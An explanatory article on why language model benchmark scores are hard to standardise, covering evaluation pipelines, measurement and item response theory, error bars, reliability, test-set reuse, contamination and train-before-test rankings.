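# Why language model evaluation is hard to standardise, and what its textbooks teach

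## What happens when a language model is evaluated

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text (the prompt) and writes more text in reply. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training on vast amounts of text gives these models a wide range of abilities, but their developers cannot easily predict which tasks a new model will be able to do, so they have to test it. An evaluation, or eval, is a procedure for giving a model tasks and scoring or judging its behaviour.

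CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introduction to evaluations that buyers use them to choose between models, researchers use them to follow the field's progress, and developers and governments use them to assess risk. These uses all depend on a score meaning the same thing whoever produced it, which is often not the case. Two teams can run a test with the same name on the same model and publish different scores, and many of the reasons lie in steps that teams rarely report with their scores.

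The most familiar kind of evaluation is the question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions (items) with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to computer science. In Chatbot Arena, people instead put their own questions to two models at once and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a ranking. Agent tasks test a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. In SWE-bench, for example, models fix real bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub. El Filali and Bedar (2026) praise it in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* for setting tasks that people actually do. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards or provoke failures. Other studies measure how much a model helps people. The RAND Corporation, for instance, asked teams to plan a biological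 attack and found that models of the GPT-4 period were not significantly more useful to them than the internet.

Multiple choice looks like the simplest of these formats, and it is popular because a few lines of code can mark a choice between four lettered options. Free-form answers are harder to mark because many different sentences can express the same correct answer, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Multiple choice makes marking easier, but there are still several steps between the question and the score.

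### One question, five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, treat a benchmark as a measurement pipeline and write the score as a nest of functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula works from the inside out, starting with D, the dataset of items. P is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the text that the model receives. I is inference, which runs model m on that text. E extracts an answer from the output and scores it, and A aggregates the item scores into the final number S. Apart from m, every input to S is a choice somebody made about the test.

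One item in their audit, for example, comes from RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. It concerns the total length of an IP packet, the unit in which data travels over the internet. If a packet has a 20-byte header and carries 32 bytes of data, how long is it? The options are (A) 84, (B) 52, (C) 60 and (D) 72. The internet standard that defines the packet counts both header and data, so the answer is 52 bytes, option B.

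The first problem is an error in the dataset. The benchmark's answer key gives C, so a model that adds the two numbers correctly loses the mark. Berriche and colleagues found the error by looking for items on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same option, and that option differed from the key's. An automated checker then compared those items with authoritative documents.

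Even with a corrected key, the item needs a prompt that tells the model how to format its reply. CyberMetric, another cybersecurity benchmark, ends its prompt by requiring the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Google's Gemma-4 mostly repeated the template without replacing the X. A model that picks B on the packet question under plainer instructions may therefore never give its chosen letter when the question uses that template.

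At inference, the evaluator also chooses how much randomness to allow in picking tokens, how long the reply may be, and when to stop. The released code of RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break. This works for a model that writes only "B", but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The first line break falls inside that reasoning, so the code stops the model before it answers and records an empty reply. When Berriche and colleagues removed the rule and allowed replies long enough for the reasoning to finish, the model's average on the benchmark rose from zero to 85.9%.

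Next, a program has to find the answer in the reply and mark it. If the model writes the correct answer, "B", followed by a sentence explaining the sum, exact match marks the reply wrong because it compares the whole reply with the key, while prefix match compares only the beginning and marks it right. The RedSage-Bench software computes both, along with a third measure that searches the reply for a letter, and its makers never named one as official. Some benchmarks count a reply with no recognisable answer as wrong, while others drop it from the total, which raises the percentage.

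Aggregation determines how much the mark on a single item counts toward the overall score, though it cannot change the mark itself. The packet question is in a group of 10,000 items, and RedSage-Bench has four other groups of 5,000 each. If the evaluator averages over all items, the question has a weight of one in 30,000. If the evaluator averages the five group scores instead, its weight falls to one in 50,000, while the weight of each item in the smaller groups rises to one in 25,000. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects of unequal size, Biderman and colleagues report that the same choice changes results by several percentage points and that papers often don't state which average they used.

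Evaluators can also do without a written reply. Where they have access to the model's probabilities, software appends each option y to the question x and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer. This method always yields a readable choice, so the extraction faults described above cannot occur. El Filali and Bedar warn that it may overrate models that happen to suit the answer format. Many commercial services also do not release the probabilities, so an outside team may have to score a closed model on its written text and an open one on its probabilities, under the same benchmark name.

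Berriche and colleagues audited only cybersecurity, so they did not test how common such faults are in other subjects. The formula applies to benchmarks in any subject, because they all need some version of all five stages. A change at any stage can alter S while m stays the same.

### From single tasks to general-purpose models

Shared tests are much older than language models, and for a long time most of these choices hardly arose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In the 1960s it funded artificial intelligence research that delivered far less than the researchers had promised. In one 1966 project, students were supposed to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After years of disappointment and budget cuts, DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether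 anyone was making progress.

Their answer, in the late 1980s, was the common task method. Raji, Bender and colleagues list its elements in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021): a public set of labelled training data, a group of competitors who build systems from it, and a referee who scores their submissions. In speech recognition, an early case, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne enlisted the US standards institute, NIST, to prepare shared speech data and judged the programme by performance on that data, as Hardt and Recht recount in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). One early dataset, TIMIT, held ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets. In a talk abstract for AAAS (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman writes that the method began as a protection against fraud and turned out to be a very good way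 for researchers to communicate.

Each system under this method did one job. A system for reading handwritten digits, for instance, could accept only a small image and return only one of ten labels, so nobody had to decide how to phrase the question or interpret the reply. In the formula's terms, there was little to choose for P and E. The referee counted errors on examples that the competitors had not seen.

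*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a collection of existing language tasks. It included some tasks with little training data, to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another, and found that one model trained on all the tasks did better than a separate model for each. GLUE thus encouraged more general models, but the models it evaluated still trained on examples of the tasks and chose answers from a fixed list of labels.

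Models such as GPT-3 (2020) removed both restrictions. A single model could now attempt any task that someone could put into words, often given only a few worked examples in the prompt. Adapting the model to the task now happened during the test instead of during training, so whoever ran the test had to devise the wording, the examples and the rule for reading the reply. Older benchmarks didn't specify these because their makers had designed them for another kind of system. Biderman and colleagues compared a selection of well-known benchmarks with the papers that introduced them, and found that common practice with present-day models differs from the original method for every benchmark except MMLU and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems).

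Three projects of the early 2020s tried to restore some shared basis for evaluation, and each addressed a different part of the problem. BIG-bench (2022) expanded the range of available tests. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as an open collection of more than 200 tasks, to which anyone could contribute if they explained why the ability being tested mattered. The organisers intended the tasks mainly for models without task-specific training.

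Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University introduced HELM, which tests models under the same conditions, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. Until then, the original papers for some major models had no test dataset in common. On the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, some developers reported scores after training on the task and others after prompting alone. The Stanford team chose 16 core scenarios, each a kind of use such as answering questions or summarising news, and seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, robustness to typing errors and toxicity. They then ran 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts and the same number of worked examples. The average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios before HELM and 96.0% afterwards. The 4,939 runs took about 19,500 hours of processor time and cost $38,001 in fees to model providers.

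An evaluation harness is software that runs benchmarks on models and records the results. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness of the research group EleutherAI, take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they supply a default way of running each. If the people who train models agree on a procedure, they use that. Otherwise they follow a clear official implementation, then agreement among evaluators, and finally their own preference among the common variants. They put the trainers first partly because trainers are harder to influence and hold more power in the field, and partly because outsiders often cannot rerun the trainers' models and must copy their methods to get comparable numbers. A default chosen this way follows a convention, which may or may not be the best way to measure performance.

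None of the three became the field's single procedure. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the benchmark (what to test) from the harness (how to run the test), and identifies 57 evaluation harnesses across machine learning.

### Four meanings of "standardise"

People who call for standard evaluations can want different things. The most modest demand is that everybody use the same test items, which GLUE and BIG-bench offered. Sharing items fixes D in the formula but may leave the rest open, which is how three implementations of MMLU could give different scores, and even different rankings, for the same models.

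A shared procedure also fixes the prompt, the run settings, the scoring and the aggregation. HELM contributed this approach, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that does badly under their prompts may do well under others. Identical treatment therefore does not guarantee that each model shows what it can do. In an extreme case, the line-break rule in RedSage-Bench applied to every model but cut off the one that reasoned before answering.

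Under a common reporting standard, evaluators may use their own methods as long as they disclose, in the same form, the code, the exact prompts, the settings and the rule for extracting answers. Biderman and colleagues call for such standards because they found no shared checklist in use. Disclosure lets readers check whether two scores are comparable, though it does not make them comparable.

The most demanding aim is agreement on what can be concluded from a score. Two laboratories could run RedSage-Bench identically, publish every setting, obtain the same 90%, and still disagree on whether the model could help to defend a real network. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that any conclusion beyond the dataset needs further assumptions, with evidence for them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) commends HELM for its uniform procedure and for publishing results item by item, but points out that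 its only test of sentiment analysis consists of English film reviews. The uniform procedure lets readers compare models on those reviews, but the scores provide little evidence about sentiment analysis in other kinds of text.

Legislation has not settled which of these meanings applies. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

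## Measurement theory: what a score estimates

A score of 85% on a reasoning benchmark records that a model answered 85% of certain items correctly on one occasion. People who rely on the score usually want to know something more, such as how the model would do on other questions, or whether it can reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to conclusion as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and A stands for the assumptions that must also hold (∧ means "and").

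The most modest conclusion concerns new items of the same kind. The measured error is an average over the n items in the test, while the quantity of interest is the average over the whole population of such items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)  and  R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to item x, y is the correct answer, ℓ is the error on one item (0 if right, 1 if wrong), and E is the average over the population. Even without a theory of reasoning, R̂ is a good estimate of R if there are enough items, they are drawn independently from one population, and they are independent of the model (for instance, it has not trained on them).

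Wider conclusions need more support. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, long served as the measure of progress in image classification. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original method in 2019, models did about 11 to 14% worse on them but kept their ranking. The classes are also lopsided, since 120 are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model classifies images better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on images in general.

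### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Researchers can watch a model classify images, but when they test reasoning they see only answers that reasoning might have produced. Psychologists call a property that can't be observed directly a construct. Statisticians represent it as a hidden (latent) variable, a quantity that differs between test-takers and makes some answers more likely than others. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to.

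In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) take their definition of validity from Denny Borsboom, a specialist in psychological measurement. On this view, a reasoning test is valid if and only if reasoning exists as an attribute of the test-takers and differences in reasoning cause differences in their answers. A test either meets this condition or doesn't, however much evidence anyone has gathered. Truong and Koyejo give the example of an imaginary coding benchmark that produces almost the same scores each time. Its questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those trained on that site. These models score highly because they memorised the solutions, so the benchmark is not a valid measure of coding ability.

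The existence condition is hard to apply to language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben finds their evidence on broad abilities fragmentary. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, raise a similar doubt about personality, which psychologists define through differences in how people think, feel and behave. Without evidence that a model has comparable inner states, personality may have no clear meaning for it. A strict follower of Borsboom could infer that no benchmark measures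 reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" are justified by how they help people describe and predict what models do.

Freiesleben prefers the 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations with other constructs and with observable results. For reasoning, he starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities. The researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, or judging whether a syllogism is valid. A separate benchmark covers each task, and a weighted average of their scores becomes the reasoning score. The researcher also predicts how that score should relate to others across many models. For example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional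 intelligence. A strong correlation with something supposedly unrelated suggests that the test measures more than reasoning, a fault that reviews have found in many current benchmarks.

Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with the network. Either the tests are bad or the human theory does not fit language models, and the scores alone don't show which. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since benchmark makers have only begun to validate their work. He defends starting from the human theory, arguing that readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. That is a good argument about what the word means, but it gives no reason to expect abilities that correlate in people to correlate in models.

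In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) approach the same gap through social science, which has long had to measure contested ideas. They borrow a scheme with four levels: the broad background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. In an earlier version of the argument, they observe that machine learning researchers seem to go straight from the concept to the instrument. One team may then build a "reasoning" benchmark from arithmetic problems and another from planning puzzles, so a dispute about which model reasons better is partly about a definition that neither team wrote down. Once the definition is explicit, people with no technical training can debate it too.

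### Why the answers alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose somebody reports that GPT-4 has a reasoning ability of 2.3 logits (a logit is a unit of log-odds, explained below). Truong and Koyejo show that this claim has at least three meanings. In classical test theory, 2.3 is the average score GPT-4 would get over many equivalent tests. In item response theory, it is GPT-4's position on a scale of some underlying capacity, which exists whether or not anyone tests it. In network models, there is no underlying capacity. Skills affect one another directly, and 2.3 only summarises a pattern of answers.

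These accounts differ about what exists, but they can fit the same data. Suppose scores on syllogisms and number sequences correlate at 0.49 across a group of models. A hidden reasoning ability that correlates at 0.7 with each task would produce this, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So would a direct effect of strength 0.49, in which skill at syllogisms improves skill at sequences. Adding more tasks rules out some structures, but Truong and Koyejo stress in their June 2026 edition that substantively different networks can still imply the same responses.

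An experiment could in principle separate the two explanations. If researchers improved a model's reasoning and changed nothing else, a valid score would rise. Such interventions are rare, so in practice researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence for validity. Experts can check whether the items cover the construct, and researchers can compare the scores with outside outcomes, related and unrelated tests, and results in other settings. Truong and Koyejo also count the consequences of using the scores as evidence, such as whether developers start to train for the test.

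### What a gap between two scores means

Anyone willing to assume a single hidden ability can say more about how scores behave. The two-parameter model of item response theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is exactly 50%.

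Suppose model A has θ = 1 and model B has θ = 0, and both answer three sets of items that all have a = 1.

| Item set | Model A | Model B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| Hard (b = 1) | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| Very hard (b = 4) | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |

The gap between the two models' scores more than triples from the easy set to the hard one and then almost vanishes, only because the items differ. A 23-point lead therefore depends partly on which questions were chosen. The same applies to progress over time, since a rise from 88% to 95% on the easy items reflects the same gain in ability as a rise from 27% to 50% on the hard ones.

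The odds of success, P/(1 − P), give a more stable comparison, because A's odds are about 2.7 times B's in every row. The natural logarithm of that ratio is a(θ_A − θ_B), which here equals one logit. If all items share the same a, as the Rasch model assumes, this gap in log-odds is the same whichever items the evaluator picks. If discrimination varies between items, the gap does too. Items with a = 2 would double it, although θ would not change.

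The scale of θ is a convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a. It therefore makes no sense to call a model with θ = 2 "twice as good" as one with θ = 1, or to compare values of θ from two analyses that have not been linked through shared items or models.

The ranking of two models depends less on the choice of items than the gap between their scores does. As long as every a is positive, the model with the higher θ has the higher expected score on any set of items. If model A scores higher than model B on one set but lower on another, by more than chance would explain, then one number per model is not enough to describe them. A benchmark that mixes verbal and quantitative reasoning can produce this reversal. Truong and Koyejo recommend checking for it and reporting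 separate scores if the items measure more than one thing.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

Even a simple percentage score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained. The two can have the same estimate but very different margins of error.

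GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198 items. If a model answers 85% of them correctly, the usual standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 80% to 90%. This interval is appropriate for generalized accuracy, because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency between runs.

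A little algebra separates the two sources. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. If the evaluator runs each of n questions K times, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is

[Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/K] / n

The first term is the variance between questions and the second is the variance within them. With one run per question, the terms add up to 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Suppose 0.03 of this comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. Ten runs per question would reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 1.2 to 0.4 points, but that of generalized accuracy only from 2.5 to 2.3. An evaluator who wants to generalise needs more questions, because extra runs soon stop helping.

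Keller and colleagues also use a generalised linear mixed model, a method that other sciences adopted long ago but AI evaluators rarely use. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, much as in the Rasch model, and it treats the questions as random draws from a larger population. The method analyses all the language models together, so each one's answers help to estimate how difficult the questions are.

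They applied it to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals, according to NIST's summary of the report. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so which model is better can depend on which quantity the reader has in mind. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

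A set of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data on penguins and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. The averages don't show this difference. Repeated runs would do more to steady the score on the logic task, where more of the variation is between runs of the same question.

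The mixed model gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions than a simple average. It offers ways to check some of them. The population of similar questions is also an assumption. Test writers seldom draw at random from a list of all possible questions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test directly whether items are independent draws from one distribution.

### Error bars, and what they leave out

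*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply ordinary experimental statistics to such scores. Its recommendations include publishing a standard error with each score and comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A answers 168 of the 198 questions correctly (85%) and model B answers 160 (81%). If we treat the scores as unrelated, the four-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points and could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so we can pair their results. If A alone is correct on 12 questions, B alone is correct on 4, and their results match on the rest, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from just above zero to about 8 points.

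Related questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. MGSM, which Miller discusses, puts the same school mathematics problems in several languages, so a model that misunderstands a problem may miss it in all of them. Miller advises treating such questions as clusters. For clusters of m questions with a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 198 questions came in 33 groups of six with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the 85% score would rise from 2.5 to 4.0 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this concern to planning evaluations, where the number of separate sources matters as well as the number of problems.

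These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, the resulting error bars are usually far too small. Using the formulas is already doubtful for the comparison above, which depends on just 16 questions. An exact calculation shows that two equally good models would split those questions 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, which is weaker evidence than the interval suggested. If a model passes all 20 tasks on a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though success on the next task were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, some of them Bayesian, which start with a range of plausible accuracies and update it with the results. If every accuracy was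 equally plausible beforehand, 20 passes out of 20 give a 95% interval from about 84% to 99.9%.

These calculations don't account for mistakes in the procedure. RedSage-Bench is so large that Qwen3.6's score of 85.9% has a sampling error of only about 0.2 points, yet the line-break rule cut that score to zero. An evaluator can use theory to identify a stopping rule as a possible source of error, but can measure its effect only by running the test again with a different rule.

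### Reliability as a share of variance

An error of 2.5 points may be trivial or fatal depending on how far apart the models are. Classical test theory expresses this through reliability. It treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = σ²_T / (σ²_T + σ²_E)

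Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the true scores of a mixed group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/106.25, or 0.94. For a group of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 4/10.25, or 0.39. With the same error, the test separates strong models from weak ones much better than it separates strong models from each other. Truong and Koyejo therefore warn against a single reliability figure, which may hide poor precision for the leading models if the items are too easy for them.

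Their 2026 edition divides the variance further, into parts due to the model, the item, the interaction between them and a remainder. Evaluators can then see whether to spend money on more items or more graders. But the calculation does not detect repeated errors. If a language model used as a grader always favours the answer it reads first, it is perfectly consistent, and its bias can raise reliability. The imaginary coding benchmark built from a tutorial site had a reliability of about 0.95, even though it measured memory rather than coding ability.

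### Is it enough to predict useful outcomes?

For a buyer, it may not matter what a score measures as long as it predicts something useful. If models with higher scores fix more of a company's bugs, the company can choose between them without deciding whether "coding ability" exists. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) partly support this view in *Measurement to Meaning*. They distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly (such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra), from a construct such as mathematical reasoning, and they ask for stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond the measurement. ImageNet also supports this view, since its rankings carried over to other image tasks even though the idea of "image classification" remained vague.

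Somebody still has to check the prediction. Freiesleben gives the example of using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, which makes sense only if those scores correlate with skill at tax forms. The predicted outcome also has to matter to the buyer. The weather model GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark, but Freiesleben and Zezulka note that energy-market planners need estimates of uncertainty, which GraphCast did not provide. Where the outcome is a human judgement, as in Chatbot Arena, the buyer must also ask whether the votes measure quality.

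A more serious difficulty is that a correlation observed in some models may not hold in others. Benchmark scores and useful work may have risen together for years because both depended on general skill. If a developer then trains a model on questions very like the benchmark's, the model's score can rise while its work stays the same. Nobody can predict this from the old correlation without some idea of what causes the scores, which is the question the buyer hoped to avoid.

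A company that can measure an outcome itself needs only a test score that predicts it, as long as the company checks that the score still does so when new models arrive. A regulator may have to decide from a test score whether an unreleased model could assist in a kind of attack that has never happened. There are no past cases to check the score against, so the regulator has to rely on an argument about what the test measures.

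## Benchmark theory: why rankings resist fixed rules

Machine learning researchers have usually asked less of a benchmark than regulators do, because they only wanted to know which of several models was better. They relied on the holdout method, which splits the data into a training set that developers can use however they like and a test set used to rank the finished models. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out in an essay for the institute that researchers put the test set on the internet, although according to statistical theory they should have locked it away. The rankings of image classifiers turned out to be sound anyway, but some of the conditions that made this possible no longer hold for language models.

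### Why a reused test set should fail

The measured error R̂ is a good estimate of the true error R only while the test items are independent of the model. Once a developer changes the model in response to a score, the model and the test items are no longer independent. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. The scores cluster around 50%, and the best sheet gets about 51.6%. Picking the best of k fixed entries inflates the score only slightly, because the inflation on n questions grows with √(log k / n). But the contestant can also use the scores to build a new entry. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all the sheets on each question. Each sheet is now right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote combines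 these small advantages. The new entry scores about 60% on the test but would still score about 50% on new questions. This inflation grows much faster, with √(k / n).

Honest researchers can make the same mistake. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates it with Freedman's paradox. An analyst has hundreds of measurements of what people eat, keeps those that correlate with blood pressure, fits a model to them and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test can indicate a strong relation where none exists, because its formula assumes that the analyst chose the variables in advance.

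### Why rankings survived in image classification

Hardt says the order of the models largely survives from one dataset to another, even though by this reasoning years of reuse should have ruined the popular test sets. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even to a similar dataset. One popular test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, on which more than 15,000 papers report results.

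The evidence that model rankings hold across datasets is now historical and comes mainly from the image classifiers of the 2010s. Models kept their order on Recht's new ImageNet photographs, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the one on ImageNet. Hardt's group also built ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They took its images from a noisy web crawl and selected them only by caption text. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular vision model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each design's improvement over its predecessors carried over too.

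Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allowed a more direct test of reuse. Contestants see a public ranking throughout the competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final result. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, so real contestants apparently do not exploit the feedback the way the random guesser does.

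Even errors in the answer key do limited harm if only the order of the models matters. Random errors pull every model's score towards chance without favouring any model. Hardt's group proved that an evaluator with unreliable annotators should collect one label per item and spend the rest of the budget on more items. This reasoning does not apply to errors that favour one model over another.

Nobody has a complete explanation of why the rankings held, but the models in each comparison had been prepared in the same way. Competitors in the ImageNet era normally trained on the same data, and for ImageNot the researchers retrained every design from scratch on the new images.

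### Models that arrive differently prepared

Language model developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. The position paper *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public figures on how much of a test appeared in their training data, and that outsiders cannot measure this. A model may therefore score higher because it is more capable or because it saw more of the test in training.

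Several audits have documented contamination, which is one way of preparing a model for a benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a broader kind of preparation called training on the test task, which means using any knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They do not consider it cheating. For example, Qwen's developers included instructions and replies in the model's early training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by its effect on benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a more direct method, in which a classifier scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the developer keeps only the top tenth of the text.

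To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which have had no separate training as chatbots. They divided them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + gN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the amount of computation used in training, α is how fast accuracy rises with log C, and c is the point at which it starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so g is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model was then fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank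 to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

The fine-tuning may simply have suited older models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked their explanation by trying to produce the gap themselves. They fine-tuned older models on the task, and these scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning, a gap similar to the newer models' lead. Training both groups further removed the advantage.

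Researchers changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Under the usual scoring by answer probabilities, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If they had simply memorised the answers, they should have had some lead in the original format too. Newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice, so their higher MMLU scores may not reflect greater knowledge.

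The adjustment also changed comparisons between developers. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after equal fine-tuning the three families performed about equally well for a given amount of computation. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. We can conclude that preparation caused the whole gap only if we also assume that fine-tuning did not erase some other real difference between old and new models.

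### Giving every model the same preparation

Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage going into the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models, letting every model prepare for the test, because nobody can reliably detect what a model has trained on.

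In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) evaluated 61 models with openly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, then tested it on that benchmark's test set. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

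Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so their rankings agreed on about 76% of pairs of models. With it, the average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had disagreed almost as much as unrelated ones, but the extra training raised their τ from 0.55 to 0.84.

To check whether similar fine-tuning had simply made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed. For models with chatbot training, the figure was only 0.51. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (weights), and almost any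 sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. It is harder to get tests to agree on models of similar strength.

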